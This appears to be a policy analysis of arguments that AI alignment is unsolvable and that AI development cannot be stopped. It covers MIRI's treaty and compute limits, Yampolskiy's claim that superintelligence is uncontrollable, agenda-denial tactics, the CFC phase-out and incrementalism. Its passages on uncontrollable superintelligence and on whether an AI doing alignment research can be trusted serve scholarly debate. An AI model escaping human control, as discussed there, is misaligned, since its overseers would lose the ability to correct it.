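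Their claim covers only superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper by MIRI's governance researchers, quotes this phrase from the book. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people with enhanced intelligence might one day solve alignment. So they call alignment unsolvable in the sense that nobody will solve it in the time available.

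They want governments to agree to an international treaty. The draft in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes an article, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. Inspectors would monitor any training that uses more than $10^{22}$ calculations. The treaty would ban using more than $10^{24}$ calculations for any training, or more than $10^{23}$ to train an existing model further.

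These limits are strict. A thousand of the leading AI chips of 2023, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would reach $10^{24}$ calculations in about a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released that year, took about twenty times as many. The limits alone would not stop people from using existing models, but developers could no longer train better ones in the usual way. The public would therefore give up more than the phrase "a ban on superintelligence" suggests.

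### What Yampolskiy claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in the paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people can never fully control a superintelligent system, however long they work on it.

One of Yampolskiy's examples is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally will stop in the middle of the motorway. A car with better judgment will pull over first, and one with still better judgment may infer that the passenger needs a toilet and drive on to the next rest stop. The most extreme version decides for itself where the passenger ought to go. The better the car's judgment, the less the passenger is in charge, so Yampolskiy thinks no version gives people both safety and full control.

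Another example is the order "Disobey!", which no machine can obey without also disobeying it. This proves that no machine can obey every possible order, but nobody needs a machine that can. Arguments from Turing's result about computer programs have the same weakness.

Yampolskiy's more practical argument is that a superintelligent system would have to stay safe indefinitely while making a vast number of decisions. Suppose each decision carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal mistake. Over a billion independent decisions, the chance of at least one such mistake would be

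$$1-\left(1-10^{-9}\right)^{10^{9}} \approx 63\%$$

This is a good reason to doubt any safety record short of perfect. But it assumes that the error rate never falls and that nobody can recover from a mistake, and more hopeful researchers dispute both.

Yampolskiy uses "unsolvable" to mean impossible in principle, but he still wants developers to prove that they can control a system before they build it, and has said governments should consider moratoriums and partial bans. He also thinks safety work makes AI safer in proportion to the effort, even if it never makes AI completely safe. An anonymous forum post, *Open letter to doomers*, calls alignment impossible, "literally and completely", and concludes that people must convince one another to stop.

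The two meanings lead to different policies. Someone who thinks alignment will merely take too long can support a halt until researchers succeed, but someone who thinks it is impossible needs a permanent ban. MIRI (2024) wants a halt that lasts until people understand the technology far better, and says it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence.

### Where these claims fit in Stone's scheme

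The danger Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy describe is mostly inadvertent in Stone's sense, since developers build the systems on purpose but don't intend the disaster. Campaigners can present it as closer to intentional by describing it as a risk that developers knowingly accepted, a move Stone observed on other issues. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so it would be difficult for them to claim they didn't know about it.

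Weiss (1989), in *The powers of problem definition*, a study of government paperwork, argued that a definition of a problem includes, at least implicitly, a theory of how to improve things. This helps explain why it matters to move from "nobody can align superintelligence" to "nobody should be allowed to build it", since only the second claim contains such a theory.

Listeners may still hear only the hopeless part. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, says its authors believe that AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. But the book's title begins with "If", and its authors are campaigning to stop the research. A reader who knew only the review would think they considered the outcome unavoidable.

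### How MIRI came to seek a halt

MIRI once came close to treating AI risk as a matter of fate. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided he had been wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called "Friendly AI". From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical foundations of alignment, and in 2017 it added a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

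On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the post began by saying humanity was clearly not going to solve alignment. It was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but MIRI's other writing from this period was nearly as bleak. In late 2021 Yudkowsky had written that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

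During 2023 the institute changed its main aim to an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It said it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. It was also more hopeful about political action, because the public and policymakers took warnings of extinction more seriously than it had predicted. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a shutdown was the magazine's most-visited page for a week.

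MIRI had always known about international agreements, but until 2023 it thought them so difficult that it put more hope in alignment research, despite the lack of progress. In 2024 it still called policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan even less likely to succeed. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives the new objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

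Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, published a dissent in the strategy update itself. She thought the institute was better at research than at public campaigning, doubted that there would be much regulation in the next one to three years, and expected technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies to achieve more.

MIRI's history is one organisation's account of its own decisions, but it is evidence that people can lose hope in a technical solution without losing interest in politics. MIRI became more political as it became more pessimistic about alignment, though only after it saw signs that politicians might listen. Members of both houses of Congress have since asked what legislation would help, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which the institute offered as one answer.

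### The claim that nobody can stop AI

Other pessimists think that AI development will continue whatever governments decide. They usually argue that a company that stops will lose customers to its rivals and a country that stops may fall behind its enemies, so each carries on even if all would prefer to stop together. Some add that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given ability, which would make a ban harder to enforce every year.

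Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, argued more broadly in its 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written* that people do not really choose the order in which they discover technologies. It pointed out that separate civilisations have often invented the same things, and that inventors often arrive at the same idea within a few years of one another. On this view, people can hurry full automation or wait for someone else to bring it about, but they can't prevent it.

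This is the clearest example of AI as fate, and it comes from a company that would profit if people believed it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticises this description of AI as a force that acts on society from outside.

The story about competition is harder to dismiss because people still make choices in it, though no single person's choice would change the outcome. Stone thought explanations of this kind did badly in politics because they leave nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. Opponents of regulation have their own reasons for telling such a story, but it could still be true.

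"Cannot be stopped" is as ambiguous as "unsolvable". Two inventors may have the same idea, but not every idea gets used, and governments have kept scientists from cloning human babies for decades. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace complained that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without seriously examining the possibility. She listed technologies that societies had held back without a world government, including nuclear power and genetically modified crops. None of them promised the military and commercial advantages that governments now expect from AI, so these examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely with AI.

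David Manheim argues in *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* (2026) that inspectors could check whether countries were keeping their promises, which leaves the question of whether countries will agree. The paper describing MIRI's treaty is more cautious. It argues that an agreement could delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, if countries adopted it now, but acknowledges that the political will does not exist and that new ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective. The most defensible version of the claim is therefore that governments *will not* stop AI, which is a political prediction that a government can help make false.

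### Combining the two claims

Can alignment be solved in time, and can governments stop development? A person can answer yes or no to each question. "In time" means before a dangerous system arrives if development continues at its present speed. The table below is this report's own reasoning.

| | Governments can stop development | Governments cannot stop development |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment can be solved in time | Fund alignment research and make developers use the results; halt only if the extra safety is worth the delay | Put as much as possible into alignment research and get the results to every developer |
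| Alignment cannot be solved in time | Halt development until somebody solves alignment, or for good | Nothing governments do will prevent the danger |

Governments are left with nothing to do only if alignment is hopeless and AI development can't be stopped. Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post takes both positions. In later work, he and Soares hold the same view of alignment but think governments could stop development if they chose to, so they favour a halt. Mechanize thinks development can't be stopped but doesn't share their pessimism about alignment.

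Few officials will be sure of either answer. Let *a* be the chance that somebody solves alignment in time and *s* the chance that governments stop development. If the two are independent, the chance that neither happens is

$$D = (1-a)(1-s)$$

Suppose an official thinks *a* is 5 percent and *s* is 10 percent. A diplomatic effort that raised *s* to 20 percent would reduce *D* by 9.5 points, from 85.5 percent to 76. If the official thought *a* was 90 percent, the same effort would reduce *D* by only one point, from 9 percent to 8. Pessimism about alignment therefore makes an attempt to stop development more valuable, as long as the attempt has some chance of working. By the same arithmetic, someone who thinks a halt is very unlikely should value alignment research more, which was roughly MIRI's position before 2023.

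The formula leaves out the downsides of a halt. The two chances are also not really independent, because a halt would give researchers more time, so a higher *s* should also raise *a*. Beliefs about alignment also affect the race. A government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone sees nothing to gain by building it first, so if every government accepted the warning, an agreement should be much easier to reach. But a single capable country that expects to keep control of its own system could still undermine it.

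### Researchers who think alignment is tractable

Many researchers reject the pessimists' first answer. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people only need to build an AI that does alignment research about as well as they do, and then check its work, rather than align a superintelligent system themselves. His main reason for optimism was that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one.

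Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers have advantages no parent or employer has, because developers can read and change every number inside a system and put it in the same situation thousands of times to see what it does. The paper describing the treaty from MIRI disputes how much this helps. Training a system sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and researchers can only sometimes identify what a group of them is doing.

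Leike's plan depends on whether an AI can be good enough to solve the hard parts of alignment while still being weak enough to trust. According to a comment on *New report*, a forum post about the treaty, people who all want AI to slow down disagree about this. Those who favour a supervised slowdown usually think current alignment plans have a fairly good chance. Others think an AI capable of doing the alignment research would already be too dangerous.

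Mechanize has also attacked the book directly. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces its complaint that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory before the disaster it predicts. This is a weakness, because if well-behaved systems are no evidence against the theory, it is hard to know what would be. But the opposite view has a similar problem, because good behaviour in systems that people can still correct is limited evidence of how a system they can't correct would behave.

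Governments can act without settling this argument. The treaty paper relies on the claim that success at alignment is "far from guaranteed", which is weaker than the book's claim. An official who thought alignment would probably work could still support a halt on those grounds, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

### Whether the message discourages people

Some critics object mainly to the pessimism's effect on people who might otherwise help. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky's post in 2023 with *Success Without Dignity*. He argued that modest efforts and some luck might be enough to avoid catastrophe, so even steps that reduce the risk only a little are worth taking.

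Yudkowsky dismisses such steps. He told the *New York Times* that anything short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. A legislator who can't negotiate a treaty but could fund safety testing might conclude that the testing isn't worth funding.

The book led at least one reader to a hopeless conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, written by someone who had not thought much about AI risk before, calls a treaty far too weak for the danger the book describes and compares it to a homeowners' association passing a resolution against violence. Asked for a better idea, the reviewer had none that seemed achievable, and suggested that a more realistic book might be called "Everyone's Going to Die". He accepted the book's answer about alignment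 for the sake of argument, but concluded on his own that development couldn't be stopped. One review can't show how common this reaction is, and nobody has yet run an experiment to measure it.

MIRI replies that people need an accurate picture even if it is discouraging. In 2024 it wrote that giving up would be a mistake, and so would "piling on optimistic assumptions". It also proposed that governments not ready for a moratorium build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide they have to. An official could vote to build one while still undecided about both questions in the table.

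## When is "it cannot be solved" a way to keep an issue off the agenda?

Someone who says that nothing can be done about a problem may sincerely believe it, or may just want nothing done. Political scientists use the term "agenda denial" for opponents' efforts to keep officials from seriously considering an issue. Calling a problem unsolvable can work well for this, because an opponent can do it while agreeing that the problem is terrible.

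### The hidden face of power

Around 1960, many political scientists measured power by who got their way when a council or legislature made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that this method missed the power to keep a question from coming up. They called the use of that power "nondecision-making", which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, procedures and institutions.

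One of their examples was a small American town that researchers had called Springdale. Its school administrators had serious grievances, but they knew the town's leaders held different values and settled everything by unanimous vote, so they kept quiet and the leaders never had to reject a complaint. An AI researcher who expects ministers to laugh at a proposed halt might likewise ask only for safety testing, and a historian would later find no record that anyone had refused a halt.

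Critics asked how anyone could study something that didn't happen. Bachrach and Baratz answered that researchers can still observe the grievance and the forces that suppress it. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions did not separate covert control from a general bias that nobody directs. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to claims of impossibility. If everyone in a capital city assumes that nobody can stop a technology, the subject may stay off the agenda without anyone deliberately keeping it off.

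### Cobb and Ross's ladder

Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross's 1997 book on agenda denial concentrated on what opponents do deliberately. They assumed that opponents try cheap tactics first and move to more expensive ones when those fail. Cherry (2007), in *Analyzing the Network Neutrality Debate Through Awareness of Agenda Denial*, describes the main levels:

| Cost to opponents | Approach | Typical tactics |
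|---|---|---|
| Low | Avoidance | Ignore the problem, deny that it exists, or call it an isolated incident |
| Medium | Attack | Discredit the people raising the issue, dispute their facts, or redefine the problem as a private matter |
| Medium | Symbolic placation | Admit the problem, then appoint a commission, postpone action or fix a small part of it |
| High | Threats | Threaten boycotts, lawsuits or violence |

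"It cannot be solved" fits best under symbolic placation, in which opponents accept that a problem exists but block the proposed remedy. It can also count as attack, a category in which Cobb and Ross include the claim that an issue is too complex for people to understand.

In the seven case studies, opponents mostly used the medium-cost tactics. Companies and other affected groups usually attacked, most often arguing that the private sector should deal with the issue. Government bodies were the main users of placation. Opponents used avoidance in three cases and threats in only one, a dispute over the abortion pill RU 486.

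Cherry found much the same pattern in the American debate over net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Opponents called the rules unnecessary, harmful and likely to cause endless lawsuits. Cherry lists no argument that the rules would be technically impossible. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that opponents often prefer other arguments to impossibility.

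### Admitting the problem and blocking the remedy

In 1993, the sociologists Peter Ibarra and John Kitsuse described this kind of argument more closely in their work on "sympathetic counterrhetorics", which accept a complaint but resist what it asks for. *Counter-rhetorics and sympathetic strategies*, which quotes a 2008 doctoral thesis by R. Tabler, lists five. A speaker can say that the remedy costs too much, that the complaint is only one person's opinion, or that the campaigners are going about it in the wrong way. The other two concern impossibility. "Naturalizing" treats the problem as inevitable, and "declaring impotence" is saying that you would like to help but lack the means.

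A legislator who says that nobody can stop technological progress is naturalizing AI risk. Saying that a small country has no influence over American and Chinese companies is declaring impotence, and the claim may well be true.

The economist Albert Hirschman called a similar argument the futility thesis in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. It holds that attempts at social change will "simply fail to 'make a dent'", as quoted in *Reactionary rhetoric*. He distinguished it from the perversity thesis, that a reform will make the problem worse, and the jeopardy thesis, that it will endanger an earlier achievement.

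Hirschman pointed out in The American Prospect that reformers have their own version of the futility thesis. They say that everyone should support a policy because history is moving that way and resistance is useless. Mechanize's essay on automation is closer to this version, since the company wants the future it calls inevitable.

Hirschman advised reformers to take claims of futility seriously by looking for the real weaknesses in their proposals, which opponents would be quick to notice, and fixing what they could. He also told them to stop warning that disaster would follow if their reform failed, and to argue instead that the reform was right and just. Campaigners against superintelligence can hardly take the second piece of advice, because preventing disaster is their main reason for wanting a ban.

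### How often opponents say it

Researchers have studied these arguments most closely in climate politics. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) identified twelve arguments used to justify doing little about climate change without denying it. They started with a list from their own experience and refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States.

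"Discourses of Climate Delay" (Lamb et al., 2020) identified twelve arguments for delaying action on climate change and placed two of them in a category called "surrender". One is that society could never make the necessary changes, and the other, "doomism", is that it is already too late. Lamb and colleagues noted that people may make such arguments in good faith and that the arguments often contain some truth. They could not say how often people used the arguments, or who used them.

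People who favour climate action can also delay it. *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern, 2020) gives the example of activists who insist on transforming society and reject smaller steps. Yudkowsky's dismissal of everything short of an effective AI treaty could similarly delay action on AI if he is wrong that smaller steps would not help.

Aronczyk, Boykoff and colleagues (2025) write in *Steering the Climate Discourse* that people who spread climate disinformation increasingly discredit solutions instead of denying the problem. The best figures on this come from *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021), which covers 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs published between 1998 and 2020. People sorted about 87,000 paragraphs by the claims they contained, and a computer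 model trained on these sorted the rest.

One of the five main categories was "solutions won't work". Among the think tanks, it was about as common as attacks on climate science and scientists in the early years, then became more common than those attacks after 2008, when Congress seemed likely to pass a climate law. The blogs continued to attack the science most often, though they too wrote more about policy over time.

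But the category's name is misleading, because in it the think tanks mainly argued that climate policies would do *harm*, especially to the economy. That argument alone made up more than 40 percent of their claims in spring 2009, as the House of Representatives prepared to pass a bill to cap emissions. Claims that clean energy cannot work followed the legislative calendar less closely. They grew over the whole period and reached their highest share in 2020, although the cost of renewable energy had fallen steeply.

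This timing suggests that the think tanks chose their arguments partly for political effect. It doesn't show that the writers disbelieved them, since people naturally discuss a policy more when Congress is about to vote on it. Across 14 think tanks, those that got a larger share of their funding from ten major conservative donors spent *less* of their effort arguing that solutions wouldn't work and more attacking science, so funding doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way.

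Attacks on people are even more common on social media. Skeptical Science reports that they made up over half of the contrarian claims in a sample of climate tweets from 2022, with targets such as scientists and activists. Opponents of climate policy do say that nothing can work, but they more often say the remedy is harmful or the people proposing it can't be trusted.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

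The history of the ozone layer shows what can happen after an industry says it has no good alternative. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics factories. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light.

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company asked politicians to wait two or three years for better science, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified several replacements, but thought all of them too toxic or expensive.

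In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), the historian Edward Parson paraphrases a 1979 DuPont report as saying that alternatives to CFCs were possible in principle but had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much, and needed ten years of research. By his account, most people took this to mean that the task might be hopeless. When the threat of regulation receded soon afterwards, DuPont and its competitors stopped looking for alternatives within a year. They had little commercial reason to continue, because customers would not buy an expensive substitute while CFCs were cheap and legal.

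British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the threat of regulation returned. At a government workshop in 1986, DuPont repeated its 1979 assessment of the substitutes, since it had done no more research. In 1979 that assessment had sounded like a reason to give up. This time, with some encouragement from environmentalists and officials, people concluded that some of the substitutes would probably be usable with several years' work and a higher price.

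In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont had accepted the idea of mild limits but protested loudly against cuts this deep, saying the alternatives were unproven. In March 1988, after another alarming scientific assessment, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that company officials still thought substitutes for key uses were at least five years away.

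DuPont began selling the first of its new refrigerants in 1991, and by the end of 1994 it was making eight blends for cars, supermarkets, homes and restaurants, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*. DuPont says it spent $500 million developing substitutes, according to MIT Technology Review. Some CFC users managed without the chemical companies. AT&T announced in January 1988 that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made partly from citrus peel. Governments later tightened the treaty, which has ended 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

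### Which came first?

Parson argues that the crucial advances all came after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half, and that companies made them because of the coming restrictions. Others think technology made the treaty possible. *Lost in ozone again* (2011), a reply to Parson, points out that DuPont identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The company had also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. Dialogue Earth uses the same history to argue that technology enabled political action.

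Maxwell and Briscoe add a commercial motive. CFCs had become barely profitable, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. But customers would pay that price only if governments restricted CFCs, so regulation could create a market for the substitutes. They also argue that the case for a ban became much stronger once industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years.

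In one version of the story, DuPont also had a secret breakthrough, which the American government used to hurt European companies. Parson traces this to a 1993 paper that accepted what executives at ICI, a British competitor, said in interviews. Maxwell and Briscoe confirm that European producers suspected a breakthrough at the time, but that suspicion is poor evidence that one had happened.

The two sides disagree less about events than about what counts as an available solution. A patent for making HFC-134a was not enough to build a working refrigerator. The chemical did not mix with the oil that lubricated existing compressors, for example, so engineers had to find new oils. Parson is therefore more convincing about when the solutions became usable. But governments in 1987 knew of plausible chemicals, and at least one major producer had reason to hope it would profit from them. Neither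 is true of aligned superintelligence, for which there is no agreed list of candidate methods.

DuPont's statements were also fairly accurate. Its first substitutes went on sale about five years after serious work resumed, close to the industry's later estimate and half the time DuPont had predicted in 1979. The 1979 report left implicit that the ten years would not begin until DuPont had a reason to start. Industry was waiting for regulation, so officials who waited for industry to find a solution before regulating could have waited indefinitely.

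### Telling a judgment from a tactic

A claim of impossibility deserves more scrutiny when the speaker gains from it. DuPont gained from delay in 1979, so officials had good reason to get a second opinion. But having an interest does not make a speaker wrong, and the people who know most about a technology often work for the companies that sell it. A claim that goes against the speaker's interest is more persuasive. MIRI, for instance, wants an international halt, yet its governance researchers say that the political will for one does not exist.

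It also helps to look at what the speaker thinks should follow from the claim. Someone who sincerely believes that a dangerous product can't be made safe has a reason to consider giving it up. A manufacturer that calls a safety standard impossible to meet and a ban unthinkable is asking everyone else to accept the danger. DuPont does moderately well on this test. It resisted deep cuts for years, but it had promised to stop making CFCs if the science became convincing, and in 1988 it said it would.

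This test needs adjusting when the speaker says the ban itself is unworkable. One can then ask what would change their mind, such as better inspections or a promise from a rival country. A sincere sceptic should be able to name something, and should usually support cheap preparations in case it happens. Someone who would oppose even a ban that worked perfectly has another reason for opposing it, and the practical objection matters less to them than they suggest.

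These tests show how much to rely on the speaker's word, not whether the claim is true. A lobbyist can be insincere and still be right that a rule is unworkable, and an honest engineer can be too pessimistic.

### Claims that AI regulation or a halt is unworkable

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI law but would stop operating there if it couldn't, because there were "technical limits to what's possible". Within days he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the law in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the code of practice that helps developers follow it. This looks only partly like the ozone story, because OpenAI and others had lobbied for changes and the final law differed from the draft Altman was discussing. OpenAI's compliance therefore doesn't show that the draft was workable.

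The same month, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published an essay about superintelligence, which their company hoped to build. They accepted that it could be extremely dangerous but argued that it would be hard to stop because it was getting cheaper to build and more people were trying. Stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even that might fail. Their argument is very close to a sympathetic counterrhetoric.

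Yet the essay also proposed an international agency to inspect the most advanced AI projects, and suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could make this practical. If inspectors could find a large project to check its safety, they could also find it to shut it down. A halt would be harder to enforce than inspections, but only in degree, because developers would have more reason to hide.

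In a June 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argued that anyone could learn to build AI from free online courses, and that stopping it would take so much oppression that there would be no society left to protect. This practical argument may be right, but he also thought the danger was imaginary and wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could, so he would presumably oppose a halt even if it were easy to enforce.

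Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in March 2023 that there was no realistic way to carry out the pause proposed that month unless governments stepped in. He then called government intervention terrible innovation policy. Someone who remembered only the first half of his first claim would think he had called a pause impossible, when his main objection was that it was undesirable.

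Officials have mostly pointed to other countries. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in May 2023 that if the United States stopped developing AI, its potential adversaries would not. Two years later, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. His answer sounds more like a real doubt than a tactic, and evidence that China would stop too might resolve it.

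The best case for these claims does not depend on anyone's motives. The ozone treaty had several advantages that an AI treaty would lack. A few large companies made most CFCs, and they could switch to selling something else. CFCs also leave traces in the air that anyone with the right instruments can measure. Even so, someone cheated, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. An illegal training run would leave no such trace in the air, and a single successful one might cause the disaster that an AI treaty was meant to prevent.

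A halt on AI would also have to last. If training keeps needing less computing power, the surveillance that OpenAI's leaders described becomes less of an exaggeration. Supporters of a halt need to address this. They could propose limits on AI research itself, but those would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

But whether other countries will stop depends partly on the people making the prediction, as was true of DuPont's ten-year estimate. China's willingness to accept a halt would depend partly on what the United States offered and on whether Chinese officials believed the United States would stop too. If each government assumes the other would refuse and never asks, neither will find out whether that assumption is correct.

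## What do governments do about problems they cannot solve?

Governments spend much of their time on problems that nobody expects them to solve. Every country pays for police and revises its criminal laws, though none has ended crime. An official who thinks alignment is hopeless could treat AI risk the same way, trying to reduce the danger a little each year without dropping the subject or banning superintelligence.

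### Muddling through

The best-known defence of this approach is the political scientist Charles Lindblom's *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959). He asked readers to imagine an administrator setting policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the administrator would first rank every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the safety of small savings. The administrator would then list every possible policy, predict all its effects and choose the best. Lindblom thought this was impossible for any complicated problem, because nobody knows enough to do it and people often don't know how they would rank two values until they face a particular choice between them.

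He thought good administrators instead compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one. They then need to predict only how the results would differ, and they can learn from similar past changes. They also choose ends and means together. Suppose two policies would do equally well on jobs and savings, but one would keep prices a little steadier and the other would raise profits a little. The administrator has to decide which of these small gains is worth more, but doesn't need a general ranking of steady prices and profits. The administrator then tries the chosen policy, sees what goes wrong, corrects it, and expects to keep doing this indefinitely. Political scientists call this procedure incrementalism.

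People who disagree about goals can still agree on a specific measure. Lindblom's example was the extension of old-age insurance, which liberals in Congress supported because they favoured welfare programmes and conservatives supported because they hoped it would weaken union demands for private pensions. Similarly, a legislator who fears superintelligence and one who worries only about hacking could both vote for safety audits of AI companies.

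Lindblom's procedure leaves out many consequences on purpose. He expected other agencies and interest groups to act as watchdogs for whatever an administrator had ignored. This works better for farmers or pensioners, who have lobbyists, than for the possible victims of a disaster that hasn't happened.

In a 1979 sequel, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, Lindblom answered critics who said that small steps never change much. He argued that frequent small changes can add up faster than rare large ones. For example, a government that lowered a pollution limit by 10 percent every year would cut it by more than half in seven years, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. A government that tried to halve the limit at once might still be debating the change after seven years.

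Yehezkel Dror made a more damaging criticism in 1964, arguing that small adjustments make sense only if the present policy is roughly acceptable and the problem isn't changing much. Superintelligence meets neither condition, because governments have hardly any policy on it to adjust and AI is changing quickly. There is also little research on how well incrementalism works in practice. Jonathan Bendor writes in *Incrementalism* that people have often cited Lindblom's theory but also misunderstood it, and that it never led to a vibrant research programme.

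### Problems without a final answer

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel, who taught design at Berkeley, and the city planner Melvin Webber argued that most public policy problems have no solution in the usual sense. They called these problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, and contrasted them with "tame" problems such as solving an equation. Someone who solves an equation knows when the work is finished, and other people can check the answer. With a wicked problem, people can't agree on what the problem is. One person may trace poverty to a lack of jobs, another to poor schools and a third to bad health, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. No remedy is simply correct, and the work is never finished. Rittel and Webber wrote that social problems are at best "re-solved", again and again.

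If they are right, the absence of a final solution can't by itself explain why governments neglect some problems, because governments spend money on many problems that have none. Voters may accept this because crime and poverty can rise or fall a little each year, and officials can take credit when they fall. The danger from superintelligence gives officials fewer chances to take credit, because nobody can publish a figure showing that it fell by 3 percent last year.

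Rittel and Webber were less hopeful than Lindblom about trial and error. A city can't easily undo a motorway it built as an experiment, because some people have already lost their homes and others have moved to be near it. They also warned that a small improvement can make a larger problem harder to deal with. A modest safety test for AI might have this effect if the public concluded from it that companies could safely build much more powerful systems.

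Alignment is only partly a wicked problem. The question of whether an AI system has aims its developers didn't intend has a true answer, even if nobody can find it. The wicked questions are how much danger people should accept in return for new medicines and whose instructions a powerful system should follow. Governments would still have to deal with these after a technical breakthrough.

### Small wins

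The psychologist Karl Weick (1984), in *Small Wins*, argued that describing a problem as enormous can prevent people from acting. A huge problem is more than anyone can think through, and it makes people so agitated that they fall back on old habits. Weick wanted reformers to divide such problems into pieces and look for small wins, meaning concrete, completed results of moderate importance.

One of Weick's examples was the early US Environmental Protection Agency. Its first head, William Ruckelshaus, had the job of cleaning up the entire environment. He started in December 1970 by telling Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit to stop polluting their rivers or face legal action. This was a tiny part of the task, but it showed that the new agency was willing to use its powers. Weick thought such results attract allies and discourage opponents, which makes further results easier to achieve.

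He also compared small wins to counting paper. Someone who is interrupted near the end of counting 1,000 sheets in one pile may have to recount as many as 999, whereas counting them in stacks of 100 limits the loss to about one stack. Elections and changes of minister interrupt policymaking similarly. An existing testing agency is likely to survive them, but a half-finished plan for dealing with AI risk may not.

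The comparison works because the pile stays the same size, but the remaining work on AI alignment could grow faster than governments complete parts of it if AI developers keep building more capable systems. Weick's argument also relies mostly on successes, so we can't tell from it how often a series of small wins produced no larger change.

### Placebo policies

Governments sometimes have to be seen acting on a problem when they don't know what would help. The political scientist Allan McConnell called this a policy trap in 2020. Frank Bandau's *Self-Inflicted Policy Traps and the Politics of Squaring the Circle* quotes his definition, in which governments face pressure to address a problem "but have limited capacity to do so". Doing nothing makes them look indifferent, but an ambitious programme may fail publicly. McConnell suggested that the least risky response is often a placebo policy,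 which shows concern without treating the cause of the problem. Tim Tenbensel's *Placebo policies won't fix crises* compares this to telling a patient to "take this, you'll feel better afterwards".

McConnell's main case was Britain's "Drugs Tsar", Keith Hellawell, a former chief constable whom Tony Blair's government appointed in 1998. He had a memorable title and plenty of press coverage, but little direct power over the departments that ran drug policy. He resigned in 2002.

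A minister who announces a placebo may badly want a solution and not have one, unlike opponents who appoint a commission to bury an issue. Whatever the motive, a placebo can give voters the kind of false reassurance that Pralle reported in the case of climate change.

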